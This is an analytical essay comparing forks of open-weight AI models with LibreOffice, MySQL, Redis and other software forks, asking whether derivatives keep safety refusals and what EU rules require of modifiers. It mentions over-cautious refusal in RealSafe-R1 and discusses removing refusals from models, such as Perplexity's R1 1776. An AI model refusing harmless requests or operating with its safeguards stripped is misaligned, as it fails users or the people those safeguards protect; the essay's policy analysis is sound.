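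The guidelines may leave room for a different result. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls computing power only an "indicative" criterion. The underlying test is a significant change, which can be a change in systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, also describes the assessment as case by case. A regulator could therefore argue that stripping the safety training from a very capable model meets the test, however little computing power it takes. The FAQ makes that argument harder because it ties the exceptional circumstances to the one-third threshold.

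The threshold applies only to outsiders, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025). Any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so if Z.ai published a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, it would be responsible for that version as the model's provider. An outsider who published the same weights would probably have no duties under this part of the Act, and even one who crossed the threshold would be responsible only for the modification.

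## Where the LibreOffice comparison holds and where it fails

Neither licences nor the law do much to make people keep a model's refusals, so the outcome depends mostly on the people who change the model. LibreOffice's history seems encouraging here. Nobody forced its founders to keep the macro warnings or the translations, and they kept both. Applied to AI models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A fork starts with everything in the files that the original's owner published.
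2. People have to rebuild whatever was not in those files.
3. The people who run a fork keep the parts they value.
4. Therefore a model's safety behaviour survives wherever its new maintainers want it.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, because the conclusion is little more than that premise applied to safety. That premise is also the one that fails for AI models.

### Copying and rebuilding

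Both kinds of fork start with a complete copy of the original. LibreOffice's founders got the whole program, including its undiscovered flaws, and anyone who downloads a model gets whatever refusals its weights produce. But almost any change to a model can disturb its refusals, so only an unmodified copy is sure to keep them.

The premise about rebuilding is also true. Robles and González-Barahona noted in 2012 that modern version-control systems gave every developer a full copy of a project's history, but bug trackers and mailing lists were still hard to copy. Someone who starts from a model's weights usually lacks much more, including the safety examples, the tests and the filters.

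However, even if somebody has to rebuild these things, it doesn't follow that anybody will. LibreOffice's developers could hardly have worked without a place to record bugs, so they arranged one. A fine-tuned model answers questions well without safety tests, so its maker may never feel the need for them.

### Evidence from other forks

A single fork may prove little, but Robles and González-Barahona studied 220, which they found by searching the English Wikipedia in August 2011. Technical reasons for forking were the most common (27%), and often the original developers had refused to add a feature. Another 20% of the forks continued a project whose owners had abandoned it or seemed likely to. LibreOffice belongs to the 13% whose founders wanted more community-driven development.

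Their table of outcomes covers 218 forks:

| Outcome | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 | 44% |
| Only the fork continued | 65 | 30% |
| Only the original continued | 30 | 14% |
| Neither continued | 19 | 9% |
| The two merged again | 7 | 3% |
| Other | 2 | 1% |

About 73% of the forks were therefore still going as separate projects, so LibreOffice's survival is not unusual. The figure for all forks is probably lower, because Wikipedia is less likely to mention a fork that failed within months, and the researchers counted a project as alive if it had shown any activity since mid-2010. Nearly every recent fork passed that test, including LibreOffice, which was less than a year old. *Two Years of Valkey* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, is more pessimistic and describes forks as typically declining soon after they start.

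The survey's bigger limitation for this argument is that it records whether projects survived, not what they kept. Four forks that people started after a company bought a project or changed its terms are more informative about that.

| Original and fork | What triggered the fork | What the fork kept | The owner's later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL, MariaDB | Oracle's purchase of Sun | The GPL, a copyleft licence | GPL, under Oracle's control |
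| OpenSolaris, illumos | Oracle's withdrawal from the open project in 2010 | Sun's open-source licence | Closed source |
| Terraform, OpenTofu | A restrictive new licence in 2023 | The MPL, and compatibility with Terraform | A licence that limits competitors |
| Redis, Valkey | Restrictive new licences in 2024 | The permissive BSD licence | Restrictive licences, with a copyleft option from 2025 |

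Oracle acquired the MySQL database in the same purchase as OpenOffice.org. While the European Commission was still examining the deal, Oracle made ten five-year promises about MySQL, according to eWeek's *Oracle Issues 10-Point Commitment to EC, MySQL Community*. The Commission seems to have taken such pledges into account when it approved the purchase, as Wolters Kluwer's *A few thoughts on Oracle's Sun takeover and Widenius appeal* explains. Michael Widenius, blogging as Monty (2009), objected that Oracle could stop developing an open-source version after five years. He later told Fortune (2016) that Oracle was the reason he created MariaDB.

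Oracle still publishes MySQL under the GPL, so his worst fear has not come true, but Oracle has kept control of the project. heise's *Can MySQL still be saved?* describes a 2026 open letter in which MySQL users and developers asked Oracle for an independent foundation, much as OpenOffice.org's volunteers had once asked Sun for one. Some of those behind the letter have since set up their own foundation.

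The in-memory database Redis is the clearest case of a broken promise. The company behind it wrote that the licence "will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018), but dropped that licence in March 2024. Eight days later, outside contributors announced Valkey, which continued the last BSD version. Foster (2024) found in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* that 12 people from outside the company had each made at least five commits to Redis in the year before the change, together making 54% of all commits. In the six months afterwards, no outsider made five or more. Foster also found that 18 of Valkey's 29 main contributors had previously worked on Redis.

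Valkey's founders also gained a project that belongs to a non-profit, the Linux Foundation. Only two of Redis's five maintainers had worked outside the company, according to Techzine. In nearly every month since the split, Valkey's developers have made slightly more commits than Redis's. That count comes from RedMonk, whose clients include two of Valkey's backers, Amazon and Google, but anyone can check it against the public record.

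LibreOffice relied at first on a few dozen experienced developers. By contrast, Foster found that none of OpenTofu's 31 main contributors had worked on Terraform, the tool it was forked from, which sets up servers and other infrastructure from text files. They were Terraform users, many of them employees of companies whose products depended on it. They could take over a program they had not written because they could read its code.

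When developers forked Sun's OpenSolaris operating system to create illumos, they lacked the source code for some components, which Sun had released only in compiled form. A computer can run compiled code, but people can't easily read or change it, so the developers had to write replacements. Someone who has only a model's weights is in a similar position, except that nearly the whole model is unreadable.

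Each of these forks kept the open licence, which supports the premise that people keep what they value. The support is weak because the founders left mainly to protect open development, so they were unlikely to give it up. The sample also leaves out projects without a lasting fork. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences since 2018, and only five lasting forks came out of them. People in the other projects may also have valued the old terms, but not enough to maintain a fork.

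More cases of this kind would not settle the question about AI models, because few users in any of them wanted the fork to drop a protection.

### How changing a model differs

Users generally want an office suite's features, and they complain when one disappears. Even the macro warning protects the person who sees it. A refusal to write a phishing message protects the intended recipient, who has no say in which model the sender uses. User pressure helped preserve LibreOffice's features, but there is less of it to preserve refusals, and some users want refusals removed. Businesses are a partial exception, since a bakery that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, doesn't want it to help customers commit fraud.

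The motives for forking differ too. LibreOffice's founders objected to Oracle's control of the program more than to the program itself, so they had good reason to keep it much as it was. People usually modify a model because they want it to do something different. Laufer and colleagues found that 23% of the derivatives they compared were labelled for a different task from their parent. Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages, and the lists shift towards English. LibreOffice kept its translations because volunteers in many countries cared about them, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model for English-speaking customers has little reason to check how well it handles Thai. These findings are based on labels, so the models may still understand languages that their makers no longer list.

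The two cases also differ in the number of copies. A person who finds a gap in LibreOffice's macro settings can report it to one project, and the fix reaches everyone who updates. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a dataset that records about 3 million links between models on Hugging Face and the models made from them. Nobody can report a problem to everyone who made those models, or persuade them all to fix it.

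Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same model usually resemble each other more than either resembles the original, so different makers tend to make the same changes. If the changes were random, about as many derivatives would become stricter as became more permissive. The finding also concerns labels, and nobody has shown that it holds for refusals in general, but the fine-tuning experiments mostly showed losses.

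LibreOffice's developers can also see what a change does to the code. If someone submits a patch that deletes a macro warning, a reviewer can spot the missing lines and reject it. A comparison of two sets of weights shows an enormous number of slightly different values, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the model will still refuse to write a fake review, so the maker has to test it. Flaws can still go unnoticed in readable code, as those in the macro settings did for a long time.

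### Who looks after a model once it is public

LibreOffice's developers publish fixes every month or so, while most model makers seem to do little further work on a model after uploading it. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 380,000 models. The median model had one author and three commits, and 71% of models had fewer than five commits.

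They also used a program to sort the models into two groups by how actively people maintained them, and 83.5% fell into the less active group. That percentage depends on the method, which would have produced two groups whatever the data looked like. Models in the active group averaged 11,390 downloads, compared with 241 in the other. Multiplied by the size of each group, these averages imply that about 90% of downloads went to the active group. This is only partly reassuring, because that group probably includes many originals from large developers, which the study does not separate from derivatives.

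Castaño and colleagues explain that some makers' software uploads the weights automatically after every training step, so a single training run can look like months of maintenance. In their data, the median time between commits was 27 minutes. Automatic uploads may help explain why *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found 524,419 changes to weight files across 52,227 language models, or about ten each, which seem to contradict the picture of one-time uploads. Research cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that later changes increasingly concern documentation and settings rather than weights.

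By the time someone discovers that a derivative has lost half its refusals, its maker may well have stopped working on it. A model that nobody changes at least doesn't lose any more refusals, but it can still become less safe in practice as people discover new jailbreaks, just as Apache OpenOffice became less secure while its code hardly changed.

### Wanting refusals is not enough

These differences undermine the premise that people who run a fork keep what they value. That premise holds fairly well in software because unchanged code usually keeps working the same way, and a developer who breaks something can find the cause and fix it. Someone who forks a model can lose behavior they wanted to keep or fail to remove behavior they didn't want.

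Refusals can survive or disappear regardless of what a fork's maker intends. The experiments with harmless training data showed that a developer can lose refusals they wanted to keep. Perplexity removed refusals from R1 1776, but they came back in the 8-bit copy. A redistributor who has never thought about refusals will often preserve nearly all of them by choosing a common 4-bit format.

The premise is most accurate for people who want to remove refusals, because they usually test whether the removal worked and try again if it didn't. Makers who want to keep refusals could likewise test the derivative against the original and repair any losses. Safety behaviour is therefore likely to survive where the new maintainers want it, test for it and can afford to restore it. Otherwise, its survival depends largely on how they changed the model.

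### What a LibreOffice of AI models would need

A defender of the comparison could reply that a hobbyist's upload is the wrong derivative to compare with LibreOffice, because it is more like a patch posted on a forum. A large, reputable organisation could take over an open-weight model and maintain both the model and its safety training for years. This is technically possible, and Microsoft and Ai2 have each done part of it.

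Maintaining safety training in a community fork would cost much more than producing a typical derivative model. OpenTofu's backers promised at least 18 full-time developers for at least five years (Linux Foundation, 2023). That is at least 90 developer-years, or $13.5 million if each developer costs $150,000 a year. A model needs fewer people to maintain code but more computing, and someone has to pay for both even when no customer has asked for a safer version. The fork would also need several funders. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the lines added to OpenTofu in its first year, so the project would have struggled if Spacelift had stopped contributing.

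Safety data is easier to get than it used to be, and the organisation could start with Ai2's published examples, as Microsoft did. It would also need examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous, or its model could become as over-cautious as RealSafe-R1. It would have to run the same tests on every release, including the compressed copies that most people use at home.

The project could copy TDF's legal structure or join an existing foundation. The Linux Foundation already hosts Valkey, as well as PyTorch, which many developers use to train models. OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, at its entry level in April 2025, according to CNCF's *OpenTofu*. A foundation can own the project's name and employ its staff, and a rival cannot simply buy the foundation. It could not stop people from removing the model's safety training, but it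 could refuse to let them use the name.

The name would matter because users can't judge a model's safety by looking at it. LibreOffice's founders lost a famous name and spent years building a new one. Even a famous name may not be enough to attract users, as the weak demand for Microsoft's version of DeepSeek-R1 suggests.

The pace of new releases may be a harder problem than any of these. OpenOffice, LibreOffice's competitor, went over a year without a release and has changed very little since, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. An organisation that had just finished making GLM-5.2 safer would have had to start again on the new weights or offer its users an older, weaker model. Starting again with each release would make its work more like the patch sets that preceded LibreOffice than like LibreOffice itself.
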